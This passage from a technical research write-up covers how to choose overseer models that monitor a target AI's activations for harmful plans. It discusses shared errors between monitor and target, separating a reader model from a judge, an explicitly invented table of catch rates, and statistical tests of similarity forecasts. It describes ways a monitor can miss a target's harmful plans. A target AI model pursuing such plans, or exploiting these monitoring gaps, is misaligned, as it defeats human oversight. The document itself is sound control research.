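### 6. Measure shared errors

Choosing an overseer next requires a collection of the target's known mistakes from the kind of work the overseer will check. The simplest measure is the share of these mistakes that each candidate approves. If a candidate approves half of 100 mistakes, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so smaller collections can reveal only large differences between candidates. The comparison must also include how many of the target's correct decisions each candidate rejects, because a candidate that rejects everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

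If known mistakes are scarce, CAPA on multiple-choice questions can serve as a rough substitute. Goel and colleagues show that it works even when a model's developer hides the probabilities, because one can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. How well the substitute works depends on how closely the questions match the real task, since two models can share mistakes in medicine but not in programming.

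### 7. Consider separating reading from judging

A model closely related to the target may read it best but also share most of its mistakes. In that case, the overseer can have the related model describe the target's activations and a model from another family judge the description. The auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5 split the work similarly between the verbalizer and the agent that drew conclusions.

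This helps only if the reader reports the facts that matter. A reader related to the target may leave out an action that it does not classify as wrong, and the judge cannot flag an action missing from the description. Asking the reader specific questions, such as what the target predicts will happen next, should reduce this risk, as should also giving the judge the transcript.

### An invented example

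Suppose a developer is choosing among three final candidates to catch a target's harmful plans. All the numbers here are invented. "Reading" is the share of held-out cases in which the candidate correctly reports the plan. "Shared errors" is the share of harmful plans that the candidate approves even when it has a correct description. If reading failures and judgement failures are independent, the candidate catches a share of harmful plans equal to reading × (1 − shared errors).

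| Candidate | Calibrated similarity | Reading | Reading without activations | Shared errors | Harmful plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: earlier checkpoint of the target | 0.90 | 80% | 65% | 70% | 24% |
| B: large model from another family | 0.55 | 75% | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| C: small model from a third family | 0.35 | 50% | 45% | 35% | 33% |

Overseer A is the most similar to the target and has the highest reading score, but B catches almost twice as many harmful plans. C shares the fewest errors with the target but does worse than B because it reads the target poorly. If a text-only reader reported the plan in 55% of cases, C would have no advantage over it as an activation reader.

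A's 5-point lead in reading is also weak evidence that it reads activations better than B. With 200 cases, the lead is only slightly larger than its standard error. Without activations, A gets 65% right by predicting what a model like itself would do, so the activations add 15 points for A and 30 for B. If the target has changed since the earlier checkpoint, A's guesses may be wrong on the cases that matter.

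If A read the plans and B judged them, the pair would catch 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of the harmful plans, only 3 points more than B alone, which may not justify running two models. If B read only 55% of plans correctly, B alone would catch 33%, but the pair would still catch 48%. Pairing is most useful when the independent judge is a poor reader. If people will do the judging, the developer needs only a reader, and the choice between A and B is close.

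### Testing a similarity forecast

The shortlist in step 3 would deserve more trust if researchers tested similarity on many pairs of models, but pairs that share a model don't give independent evidence. Suppose one of 20 models has unusual activations, reads other models badly and is hard for them to read. All 38 ordered pairs that include it would show low similarity and poor reading, but they are evidence about only one model. Tsatsos describes a similar problem with overlapping training data. Any two of the eight test rounds on XSTest shared six of their seven groups of training prompts, which made the confidence intervals too narrow by an unknown amount.

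A Mantel test, which shuffles the models' names, accounts for the overlap between pairs that share a model. The researcher puts the similarity scores in one square table and the reading scores in another, with a row for each monitor and a column for each target. The researcher then shuffles the names in the similarity table, moving each model's row and column together, and recomputes the agreement between the tables. The p-value is the share of shuffles that agree at least as well as the real arrangement. An unusual model's low similarities stay together in every shuffle, so they count as one coincidence. Six models allow 720 arrangements, but four allow only 24, so with four models p can't fall below about 0.04.

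Shuffling model names only within families is a harder test, because it leaves unchanged which pairs belong to the same family. Similarity passes only if it predicts something that family membership does not. Five families of four models allow about 8 million such shuffles. Models in a family often differ in size, so the researcher still has to account for size.

A forecast that involves any fitting, such as a regression or a cut-off, also needs a test on new models. A test on randomly held-out pairs is too easy, because the remaining pairs show which models read well and which are easy to read. Holding out one of 20 models, both as monitor and as target, leaves 342 pairs for fitting, but these still include the model's close relatives. A stricter test holds out the whole family, which leaves 240 pairs if the family has four models.

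Bakker and Louizos's evaluation comes close to this design, but it tested probes and source calibration rather than a similarity forecast. They held out each model in the pool in turn. They also tested three models from families outside the pool, after fixing all their choices. The table gives AUROC for the calibrated probes.

| Task | Targets in the pool | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
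|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trivia answer | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| BeaverTails | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |

Performance within the pool predicted performance on the new models well for trivia, but greatly overestimated it for safety on two of the three. The BeaverTails results are noisy because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the new models' responses were unsafe, but performance also dropped on Toxic-chat. A forecast based on representational similarity could fail in the same way, which is a strong reason to hold out whole model families when testing it.

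The forecast also has to beat simple predictors, such as shared family, monitor size and target accuracy. Goel and colleagues' regressions are a useful template for this comparison because they predicted each judge's scores from both similarity and the judged model's accuracy.

Target accuracy can predict which targets are hard to read, and did so almost perfectly in Bakker and Louizos's trivia tests, but it can't help anyone choose between monitors because it is the same for every monitor of a given target. A similarity score that is low for all weak targets would have the same limitation, yet would still correlate strongly with how well monitors read targets across all pairs. To avoid being misled by this, a researcher can compute Kendall's tau separately for each target and average the results.

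Even tau does not measure how much reading score is lost by choosing the wrong monitor. That loss is the regret, the best monitor's reading score minus the score of the monitor the forecast ranks first. Suppose five monitors would score 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.50 on a target. A forecast that reverses the first four and correctly puts the worst monitor last has a tau of −0.2 but a regret of only 0.03. A forecast that puts the worst monitor first and the others in the right order has a higher tau, 0.2, but a regret of 0.30.

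If the overseer trains the top two monitors instead of one and keeps the better one, the first forecast's regret falls to 0.02 and the second's to zero. A study should therefore report regret for several shortlist lengths, alongside the regret from choosing by family or size. It should also pick the best monitor on one set of test cases and score it on another, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

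Such a study is feasible. Eight models form 56 ordered pairs, and training all of them would take about 800 processor-hours, at roughly the 14 hours per pair that a 4B monitor needed in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. The eight model names can be shuffled in 40,320 ways, enough for a useful permutation test. Anchored probes would take much less compute, so researchers could first use them to run the same test on a larger set of models.
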